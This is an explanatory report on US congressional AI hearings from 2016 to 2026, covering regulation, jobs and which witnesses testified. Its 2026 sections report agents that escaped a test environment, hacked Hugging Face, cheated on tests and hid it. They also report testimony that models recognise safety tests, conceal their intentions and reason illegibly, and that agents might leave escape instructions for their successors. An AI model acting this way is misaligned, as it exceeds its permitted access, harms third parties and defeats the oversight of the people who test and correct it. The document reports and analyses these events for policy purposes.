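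Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, was the only witness from outside industry. He pointed out that the government had missed its 2019 goal of doubling federal money for AI research. Budd asked all four witnesses whether they would benefit from government data in a form that AI could use, which Horvitz and Moore had requested in 2016.

Ng asked senators to treat industrial AI separately from consumer AI in any new rules. There is a good case for this because a system that finds faults in machine parts cannot become a teenager's companion. In 2023, IBM had argued for rules on particular uses of AI for a similar reason. But the difficulty Mazie Hirono raised then also applies here, because a factory may run its equipment with the same general model that people talk to at home.

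### A roundtable in April and a security hearing in June

On 16 April a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable instead of a formal hearing. Burlison, a Missouri Republican, began by praising the industry. One panellist's company used AI to automate its factories, which Burlison called the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had seen. He later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

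The other members mostly talked about their worries, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story that the office of Dave Min, a California Democrat, republished. Democrats raised federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI's energy use, and the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about deepfake pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.

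Anthropic had recently announced that it would offer its Mythos model only to selected customers because it was so good at hacking, which also worried many members. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, did not think AI would kill everyone, but wanted the government to "seriously fund" safety research. Cruz had asked the same question in 2016 as a joke about Skynet, but Crane was serious, although his party mostly favoured lighter rules.

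Seven weeks later the House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on how frontier models and AI agents were changing computer security. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among the witnesses Sandra Joyce of Google and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers had set up. The committee's Republican majority put "the Need for US Leadership" in the headline of its summary, *ICYMI* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committee had considered AI agents as a security problem before the summer's incidents, but the majority presented the subject mainly as a reason for the United States to stay ahead.

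### The summer's incidents

On 22 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the open-model platform whose head had testified to the House in 2023. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The journal also lists reports of possible rogue behaviour from Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Frontier Security, which was using a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

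OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli start-up, which may have accidentally left the test environment connected to the internet. That would explain how the models could reach outside systems, but not why they attacked them.

The next week Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, brought up the incident at a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks. In 2025 she had asked whether NIST should set standards. She now wanted the government to lead the testing of frontier models, with help from its national laboratories and experts in biological and nuclear security, according to *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, a press release from the committee's Democrats.

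House Democrats wanted hearings about the incidents themselves. On 10 August Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters. The first asked Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Casar and the other signers wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They also wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond".

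The other two letters went to OpenAI and Anthropic. They contained 23 numbered questions and set a deadline of 24 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. Twenty-nine members signed the letter to OpenAI.

The Democrats had to ask Johnson because a minority cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena. A House rule entitles the minority to a day with its own witnesses, but only once the majority has decided to hold a hearing on the subject. Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund testing but not to require approval of models. Stanciuc reported that Johnson called the meeting productive and talked about a "light touch" framework.

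### An investigation, a briefing and a White House meeting

Hawley, as a Republican chair, did not need the speaker's help. By 10 September he had opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote to Altman that the company had been "reckless" not to act more drastically once its staff knew that the agents had gone rogue. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade.

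CyberScoop reported that he set a deadline of 1 October for internal messages and technical records. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report. Senators of both parties sent the company separate questions that week, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, arranged a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September about what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had become one of the field's best-known critics; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. In his letter to colleagues, Sanders pointed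 to Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI took the dangers seriously.

Like Sanders's briefing, Schumer's first Insight Forum in 2023 was closed to the public, but many of its participants were technology executives. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on Sanders's programme. Sanders had also introduced a bill to pause AI development, an idea that no senator at Altman's hearing in May 2023 had supported.

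On 29 September President Trump and Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to safety values, including "layers of controls and audits", and Trump called it "morally binding". The signers accepted that each company was responsible for developing its own technology safely. The next afternoon, senators argued about the lack of a penalty for breaking a moral obligation.

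On the day of the White House meeting, Hawley announced that he would introduce a liability bill, and a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face incident. The group asked for a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, but did not ask for money. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

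### "Rogue AI", 30 September

Hawley held the hearing in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. The committee's official hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The ranking member was Andy Kim, the New Jersey Democrat who had asked Cruz's witnesses in 2025 what the race with China was for.

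LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, an article for an association of privacy professionals, that Hawley was unsure in his opening remarks whether AI would lead to human extinction. Hawley said his main concern was the growing number of cyberattacks by AI agents, and he listed recent attacks on government agencies. The article's title fits the catastrophic-risk frame, since "rogue" implies a loss of human control. But Hawley's examples of damage, an agent that crashed a hospital emergency room and another that shut down a bank, were large accidents of the kind that courts already handle.

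Chris Painter, the president of METR, described the Hugging Face incident to the senators. He wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that he wanted policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking ability. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

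The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack "an offshoot" of that larger effort. About one agent in 14 took part, but 700 is a large number of agents for a company's staff to notice and stop, especially when they are trying to hide what they have done.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies what he calls scheming, when a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing some other goal. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), he wrote that such behaviour had until recently existed only in thought experiments. He told the subcommittee that models increasingly recognise safety tests and hide their intentions during them. This makes a good test result less reassuring, because a developer cannot easily tell a safe model from one that behaves well because it knows it is being tested.

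To address that problem, he told Congress that developers should let qualified outsiders work inside the company with the same access as employees, and should test models throughout development as well as at the end. He said they should also monitor models during training and use, and keep the models' "chain of thought", the working that a model writes out before it acts, in a form that people can read. He also wanted developers to study training until they could predict its results, as other engineers can. Apollo offers a monitoring product and would be a natural supplier of outside testers, so he had a commercial interest in some of this advice, although the reasons he gave for it do not depend on that interest.

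Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and could not fully follow it. Another model could perhaps learn to translate, he said, but that was "a very brittle solution". This weakens his own recommendation on readable reasoning, because Congress can order a company to keep a record of a model's reasoning, but nobody yet has a reliable way to keep that record intelligible.

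### Kokotajlo's case for slowing down

Daniel Kokotajlo forecast the future of AI as part of his job at OpenAI. He resigned in 2024, partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly, and now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. In his opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence and planned to get there by having AI do the research. He saw about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn thought it could happen within two years.

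Kokotajlo said people today are like managers who supervise AI employees. Once companies automate research, he said, people would be more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI. They would depend on explanations written by the AI systems, and events would move faster than they could follow. He expected groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that had attacked Hugging Face.

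He also argued that people were becoming worse at noticing when a model had the wrong goals. He said models were recognising tests, and their reasoning was becoming harder to read. They were also becoming better at hacking than any person, so a misaligned model might be able to erase the evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

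The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was transparency, which would require companies to give outsiders their incident logs, the amount of computing they use for safety research, and information that helps predict how fast their models will improve. He said that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident, for six days on site. He compared this to inviting an inspector to Jurassic Park to investigate one death while refusing to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs.

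Kokotajlo's second recommendation went further than anything Altman had proposed in 2023. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to about 10 per cent. The freed computing could go to serving customers, lowering prices and safety research. Officials would need to define AI research precisely, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and companies would have a strong reason to relabel their work.

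The proposal offers a way to tell whether AI companies that ask for regulation mean it, a question that divided people after Altman's testimony. Kokotajlo said Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". If they were sincere, he said, progress towards automated research at their companies would visibly slow, but he had not seen that happen.

### Who should pay

Hawley proposed liability as the remedy. He argued that an AI system is a product, so the normal rule should apply: "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) also presents product liability as the centre of the hearing. Hawley had preferred lawsuits to a new agency in May 2023, and the parents' testimony in 2025 had given him a reason to press for them. He used the incidents of 2026 to argue for the same remedy for loss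 of control.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that existing law would cover some cases. A victim could sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. Criminal law fits less well, because hacking statutes usually require proof of intent and were written with human defendants in mind. Ohm expected the courts to produce "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress did nothing.

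He proposed that Congress amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law that Schatz had mentioned in 2017, so that people could sue the developer or user of an AI agent that carried out a cyberattack. He also proposed strict liability for physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under that standard, a victim has to prove only that the product caused the harm, not that anyone was careless.

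Hawley's slogan describes strict liability, but the bill he announced the day before was narrower. It would make companies liable for "reckless" design, so a victim would have to show that the company had disregarded a serious risk, which is harder than proving negligence and much harder than meeting a strict liability standard. Ohm's strict standard might not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, since nobody was hurt and a site for sharing models may not count as critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would probably have had to rely on Ohm's first proposal. The co-sponsor of Hawley's bill was Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

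Liability also depends on knowing who did the damage. Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because many might never become public. Kokotajlo predicted that models would learn to hide their tracks, which would make this problem worse. A company has less reason to fear lawsuits over attacks that nobody can trace to it. Hawley's remedy therefore needs some of the transparency that Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn asked for, though transparency rules could do some good even without new lawsuits.

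Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, discussed a different danger, people using AI to attack power or water systems. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attackers, and not necessarily inventing new methods. He described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had replaced the default passwords on its equipment. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks, he said. He asked for updated laws on sharing information about threats and a clearer federal contact during an attack. These requests were cheaper and less controversial than the other witnesses'. They would help whether the attacker was a criminal or a runaway agent, but would not change how companies build models.

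### China as a reason not to slow down

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were closer to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because China would not pause. Ashley Moody of Florida instead asked about fraud, harm to children and the reporting of incidents.

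Gary Peters, who had been the ranking member at the first AI hearing in 2016, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place" because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not adopt similar limits. Gallego doubted that China would go without limits. He asked why a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would let rogue agents loose in an economy it controlled so closely. Dewey Murdick had made a similar point about chatbots to the House in 2023.

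Gallego's argument counters the idea that China would tolerate uncontrolled agents at home. It answers Peters's worry less well, because a government can suppress such agents in its own economy and still build more powerful models for its armed forces or for export. According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo thought that slower American development would also slow China's. This would follow if Chinese companies depended heavily on American advances, and the United States would then lose less of its lead from a unilateral slowdown than Ernst feared.

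Democrats asked for mandatory rules. Kim said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that the government had to make sure the companies' promises were not "empty declarations". Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearings of 2023 and 2024, promoted a bill he had written with Hawley for a federal programme to test advanced AI and examine threats to civil liberties, competition and jobs. Hawley was therefore closer to the Democrats on the panel than to most of his own party.

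Hawley also rejected outright the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as part of a national AI law. An exemption might let competitors agree to slow down together, which antitrust law can make risky, but Hawley called it collusion. He said the companies wanted to write the regulations themselves and avoid responsibility for their products.

### Altman's absence

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on a Friday, five days before the hearing. The spokesperson said the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties and looked forward to working with Hawley on a law to raise safety standards.

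The five witnesses testified under oath, and two of them described OpenAI's conduct in detail while no one from the company was there to correct or explain it. Five days was short notice for a chief executive, and OpenAI may well have been busy with private meetings in Congress, but such meetings leave no transcript and the people in them are not under oath. Companies had also stayed away from Hawley's chatbot hearing a year before. Altman had testified in 2023, when Blumenthal treated him as a partner in writing rules, and in 2025, when Cruz treated him as a national asset.

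### Innovation again, and plans for 2027

After the incidents, other committees still framed AI as innovation. On 15 September, the day before Sanders's briefing, the House Science Committee heard from two AI companies, Pano AI and Resilitix AI, at a hearing on using technology to predict and respond to disasters. The committee Democrats' *Innovation in Disaster Prevention* (2026) lists them alongside the American Flood Coalition and the Earth Fire Alliance. At the time, Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management was preparing a hearing on AI as the cause of a disaster.

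On 1 December the same committee's research subcommittee held "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, chaired it. According to the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026), the witnesses were Gevorg Grigoryan of Generate:Biomedicines, Olivia Gámez Holzhaus of Rhodium Scientific, Donald Overton of the veterans' organisation A11yVets, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. The hearing's title presented AI's benefits as established, unlike that of Cruz's 2016 hearing, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", which left open what effects AI would have.

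By then Congress was planning for its next term, which begins in January 2027. On 20 November, after the midterm elections, Senate Democrats were debating how to limit AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A select committee is a panel that the Senate creates for one subject, outside the permanent committees. This one could hear about cyberattacks, chatbots, jobs and China in one place, whereas Hawley had needed two subcommittees, one for crime and one for disasters, to hold his two hearings. Its influence would depend on whether the Senate let it write bills or only hold hearings and make recommendations.

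## Jobs as a subject of hearings, 2016 to 2026

A select committee could also take over hearings on jobs, the oldest of these subjects. At the first AI hearing in 2016, Bill Nelson asked what truck drivers should do if machines replaced them, and the witnesses recommended training. Committees have since held at least ten hearings mainly about AI and work. Witnesses' estimates of which jobs are at risk have changed a good deal, but training has remained the usual recommendation.

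### "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work", 24 September 2019

Three months after its ethics hearing, the House Science Committee returned to AI in its research subcommittee, chaired by Haley Stevens, a Democrat who represented part of southeastern Michigan. The first problem she named was "job loss that will occur" as technology spread (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, 2019). In the same sentence she said that companies in her district could not fill their vacancies, and she wanted members to discuss how jobs would "transform, rather than disappear".

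Her witnesses, none of whom represented a union, were Arthur Lupia of the National Science Foundation, which funds university research; Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Rebekah Kowalski of the staffing company ManpowerGroup; and Sue Ellspermann, the president of Ivy Tech, Indiana's community college system.

Staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology gave members a background paper with several estimates of the jobs at risk. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, led by Mark Muro, estimated that about a quarter of American jobs, or 36 million, faced high exposure to automation. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate about half of all work.

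Both figures could be right, because McKinsey counted tasks and Muro's team counted jobs. Muro's team called an occupation highly exposed if machines could do at least 70 per cent of its tasks. Machines could therefore do half the country's work while most jobs stayed below that threshold. The estimates were not independent, though, because Muro's team used McKinsey's data.

Neither was a forecast of unemployment, because an exposure figure cannot show whether an employer will dismiss a worker, give the worker something else to do, or expand. The staff gave the example of cash machines, which took over one of a bank teller's tasks. Tellers then had more time to help customers, branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them and hired more people. The staff did cite one forecast that driverless vehicles would eliminate 1.3 million to 2.3 million jobs over 30 years, but thought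 it nearly impossible to predict how many jobs the vehicles would create.

Brynjolfsson told members that "massive unemployment is not the challenge of our era". He and two colleagues had studied occupations task by task and found few, if any, that machine learning could take over completely. Reading scans, for example, is one of a radiologist's roughly 27 tasks, and software that does it is little help with most of the others, such as counselling patients. He worried instead about slow productivity growth and about inequality, since nothing in economics guarantees that everyone gains from new technology.

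He has been right about unemployment so far. He also wrote that people would "almost surely" outperform machines at most tasks for decades. That prediction looks doubtful now that AI agents match professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Kowalski, whose company finds workers for employers, thought the main problem was a shortage of skilled workers. She reported that 87 per cent of employers planned to keep or increase their staff as they adopted digital technology, and 9 per cent planned cuts. She said manufacturers would create 3.5 million jobs over ten years while 2.7 million of their workers retired. But employers' plans for the next year or two were a poor guide to how a quickly changing technology would affect jobs.

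### Training, and the proposals nobody discussed

Kowalski's example of good training was a 12-week course for military veterans, run with Rockwell Automation, whose graduates earned on average twice their previous pay. Ellspermann described Ivy Tech, a much larger system with 150,000 students. It had shortened many courses from 16 weeks to eight, because adults were more likely to finish them, and it expanded or shrank programmes to match local demand for workers. Its goal was for 80 per cent of graduates to earn more than the median wage a year later. The share had risen from 38 to 45 per cent in two years, but most graduates still did not earn more than the median. This was the only measure of results for a whole training system that members heard.

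Ellspermann also wanted Congress to let states spend some of the surplus in their unemployment insurance funds, which employers pay into, on retraining. Indiana's fund had a surplus of about $900 million. The money would retrain workers when their employer decided to bring in new technology, before anyone lost a job. Lupia pointed to research, including a project to build simulations in which 50 trainees at once could shadow an expert such as a master plumber.

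Brynjolfsson proposed the broadest list of remedies. He wanted better education, more research money, more skilled immigrants, more new businesses and changes in who gets the gains from growth. He said Congress should tax capital and labour at similar rates, expand a tax credit for low-paid workers, and make companies treat workers as stakeholders alongside shareholders. Stevens called his recommendations "cogent and solid" and then asked him about ethics, and no member asked about tax or company law.

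The Brookings summary that Stevens put in the record proposed subsidised jobs and a benefit for all displaced workers, but those did not come up either. She had asked in her opening statement whether companies would routinely use AI to monitor their workers, but nobody returned to the question. Nobody suggested giving workers a say, through unions or otherwise, in how employers used AI.

### Estimates after ChatGPT

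| Hearing | Chair | Witnesses came from | Main claim about jobs | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work" | Haley Stevens, Democrat | A science agency, a university, a staffing company, a college | A quarter of jobs are highly exposed | Training, research |
| October 2023, "AI and the Future of Work" | John Hickenlooper, Democrat | Two companies, a law firm, a community organisation | AI will affect 40 per cent of working hours | Training, national rules |
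| September 2024, "Reading the Room" | John Hickenlooper, Democrat | A health provider, LinkedIn, two AI education and policy groups | Most jobs will combine people and AI | Training in how to use AI |
| July 2026, "The Impact of AI on the Workforce" | Jim Banks, Republican | Research and workforce groups, a business bureau | No mass displacement yet, but weaker entry-level hiring | Better data, training |

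The last three took place in the employment subcommittee of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP). On 31 October 2023 Hickenlooper said he expected to show that there was "nothing to be afraid of", according to the Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024). Mary Kate Morley Ryan of the consulting firm Accenture estimated that language models would affect 40 per cent of all working hours, but immediately added that they would not replace 40 per cent of those hours.

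Accenture and the World Economic Forum had sorted more than 19,000 tasks in 867 occupations by whether a language model could do the task or help a person do it. The most replaceable work was in offices. Models could automate 81 per cent of the working time of clerks who check and authorise credit, and 70 per cent of that of management analysts. They could help with 80 per cent of a mathematician's time and 72 per cent of an editor's.

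That was a large change from 2019, when Muro's team found that 24 per cent of tasks were exposed in jobs requiring a degree, against 55 per cent in other jobs. Brynjolfsson had therefore advised schools to teach what machines could not do, such as creative work. By 2023 Mike Braun, an Indiana Republican and the ranking member, was worried that AI could "get into areas of creativity". The recommended remedy was still mostly education and training, though workers could no longer be confident that more education would make their work less exposed. Morley Ryan recommended apprenticeships and training in AI, both of which Accenture helped its clients provide.

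Bradford Newman, a lawyer who represented AI developers, proposed more for displaced workers than anyone else on the panel. In 2018 he had helped a Minnesota congressman draft a bill that would have required 60 days' notice before AI displaced workers and created a federal programme to retrain them and find them jobs. It would also have stopped employers from relying on AI alone to make employment decisions. The congressman left office before introducing it. At the hearing, Newman mainly argued for one federal law to replace differing state and local rules. The senators asked more about skills and how businesses could use AI than about people who might lose their jobs.

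Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said workers needed a say when employers introduced AI tools, and promoted his bills on automated management and surveillance. No worker or union representative was on the panel to discuss them. In September 2024, a statement from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, and a letter from a nurses' union appeared only among the written submissions, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Reading the Room* (2025).

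### Unions on the panel

The full HELP Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, held a broader hearing on 9 October 2025. It invited Carlos Aramayo, who led a branch of the hospitality union UNITE HERE in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. In *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, Aramayo (2025) was as concerned with how AI managed workers as with whether it replaced them.

Hotel housekeepers used to get a list of rooms and choose the order, alternating between checkout rooms, which need a full clean, and easier ones. Many hotels now use software to set the order. The union asked more than a hundred housekeepers to record their assignments. One had 11 rooms on two floors, and the program made her switch floors four times with a heavy cart. Others got all their hardest rooms first. Such assignments make housekeepers rush, Aramayo argued, and they already had the highest injury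 rate in the industry. Estimates of job losses would not include this effect, because the housekeepers are still employed.

His union had negotiated about a hundred agreements on new technology, some of which let the software recommend an order but not impose one. He asked Congress to fund training centres run jointly by unions and employers, but he wanted workers to have power over the technology as well as training to use it. He also asked Congress to make it easier to join a union, regulate bias, and involve workers in designing technology.

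Bernie Sanders, the ranking member, brought a much higher estimate from a report his staff had just published, that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Companies had attributed 17,375 job cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025, according to MeriTalk (2025), a news site on government technology. That count gave little support to an average of nearly ten million losses a year, though it does not disprove a ten-year forecast. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, warned that even the count was unreliable, because blaming AI can be a "socially acceptable" way to explain layoffs.

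In 2026 the Republican-controlled House Education and Workforce Committee held most of the hearings on the subject, in its series "Building an AI-Ready America". At the February hearing on AI at work, Democrats stressed displacement and misuse by employers, while Republicans stressed growth, according to ACTE (2026), an association for technical education. Morley Ryan testified again at a March hearing on employer-led training, where nobody represented organised labour, according to Legis1's *House Panel Pushes Employer-Led Training as AI Reshapes the American Workforce*. On 24 July a local officer of the Communications Workers of America testified in Georgia alongside a farmer and the head of a biotechnology company, at a hearing about the opportunities AI was creating (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, *Building an AI-Ready America*, 2026).

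### What members said in 2026

On 29 July Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, opened the Senate subcommittee's hearing by asking who would benefit from the trillions of dollars investors expected AI to generate. He said there was no sign yet of the mass displacement some people predicted (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Holds Hearing on The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, 2026). But he said companies were hiring fewer beginners, partly because of AI, and he thought this could do lasting damage because people learn many skills in their first job.

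This is a serious problem for apprenticeships and training at work, the usual remedies that witnesses had recommended since 2019, because both depend on employers wanting beginners. Justin Heck of the non-profit Opportunity@Work made the related point that people argued about whether AI would replace or assist workers and neglected how workers move from one job to the next (Heck 2026, *Written Testimony of Justin Heck, Opportunity@Work*).

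Banks proposed better statistics, through a bill he had introduced with Hickenlooper and two other senators. He closed with the need to "beat China in the AI race", so even a hearing about workers ended on competition with China. The Senate HELP Committee's *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026) lists five witnesses, none from a union. Eight days earlier, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had announced a package of bills meant partly to prepare workers for disruption, according to Legis1.

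The employment figures still fit Banks's description in the autumn. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, though employers cut 6,000 jobs (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies attributed to AI, about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). Layoff counts exclude young people whom companies never hired, the group Banks was worried about.

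Public concern predates these figures. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey that Stevens's staff cited, 65 per cent of respondents thought computers and robots would probably or definitely take over many jobs. By September 2025, nearly half of American workers expected AI to reshape their own jobs within five years, according to CADE's *US lawmakers debate promise and risks of artificial intelligence*.

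### Why the remedies stayed narrow

Congress held many hearings on AI and jobs, but jobs were seldom the main concern at the most prominent AI hearings. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal called job losses his biggest nightmare, but the senators then spent most of their time on deception, elections and licensing. Even the hearings about work produced few proposals beyond worker training.

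Committee jurisdiction explains part of this. The Science Committee oversees research, so it could do little about Brynjolfsson's tax proposals. In a letter asking Stevens for a wider tax credit for retraining, the staffing company Kelly Services acknowledged that her committee had no authority over the credit. Other committees held hearings too, including the House Budget Committee in September 2020. But HELP and the House Education and Workforce Committee, which handle labour law, also talked mostly about training.

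Disagreement among economists explains less. The only economist members heard from in 2019 did not expect mass unemployment, and neither did any other witness they heard. This reassurance may have made the problem seem less urgent, but that is different from confusing members. Clear disagreement came later, with Sanders's estimate. Experts disagreed at least as much about catastrophic risk in 2023, yet senators still discussed licences and a new agency.

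The hearing record best fits a pattern of answering job displacement with training. Training appeals to both parties because it helps workers without restricting employers, and it suits the colleges, consultants and staffing companies that testify about it. It also makes workers responsible for adapting, which leaves less reason to discuss layoff notice, income support or collective bargaining.

Even so, Congress was slow to fund job training. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, complained in October 2023 that his bill to let students use federal Pell Grants for short job-training courses had been waiting for nine years, although about 60 sitting senators had sponsored it at some point. Congress made that change in the budget law of July 2025. The main federal job-training law has operated on an expired authorisation since 2020.

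## Who was invited to testify

At most of the hearings on jobs, unions sent letters while others testified. At their other AI hearings, committees also had to decide who would testify and who would only submit written statements.

### Seventy-three witnesses at 18 hearings

The table covers everyone who spoke at 18 hearings between 2016 and 2026. The hearings are prominent or show one frame clearly, and are not a random sample. A different selection would change the totals. For example, including the June 2019 hearing at which the House Oversight Committee questioned agencies about face recognition would add government witnesses.

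| Hearing | AI developers | Other companies | Academics | Civil society | Government | Evaluators and former staff | Affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016, "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2017, "Digital Decision-Making" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2018, "Game Changers", Part I | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| April 2018, "Game Changers", Part III | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
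| June 2018, "With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2019, House Intelligence hearing on deepfakes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2019, "Societal and Ethical Implications" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2019, "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2023, "Advances in AI" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
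| May 2023, "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2023, "Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| July 2023, "Principles for Regulation" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September 2024, "Insiders' Perspectives" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 May 2025, "Winning the AI Race" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 May 2025, "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
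| 16 September 2025, "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| September 2026, "Rogue AI" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| December 2026, "Innovation at Work" | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 18 | 14 | 13 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

Each witness counts once, by the role in which they testified. Developers are organisations that build or host AI models for others to use, so OpenAI is in that column even for its years as a non-profit. Chipmakers, investors, trade associations and firms that mainly use AI are under "other companies". Academics work at universities, colleges or scientific institutes. Civil society covers think tanks, charities, professional bodies and campaign groups. Evaluators test models they did not build, and former staff testified about companies they had left.

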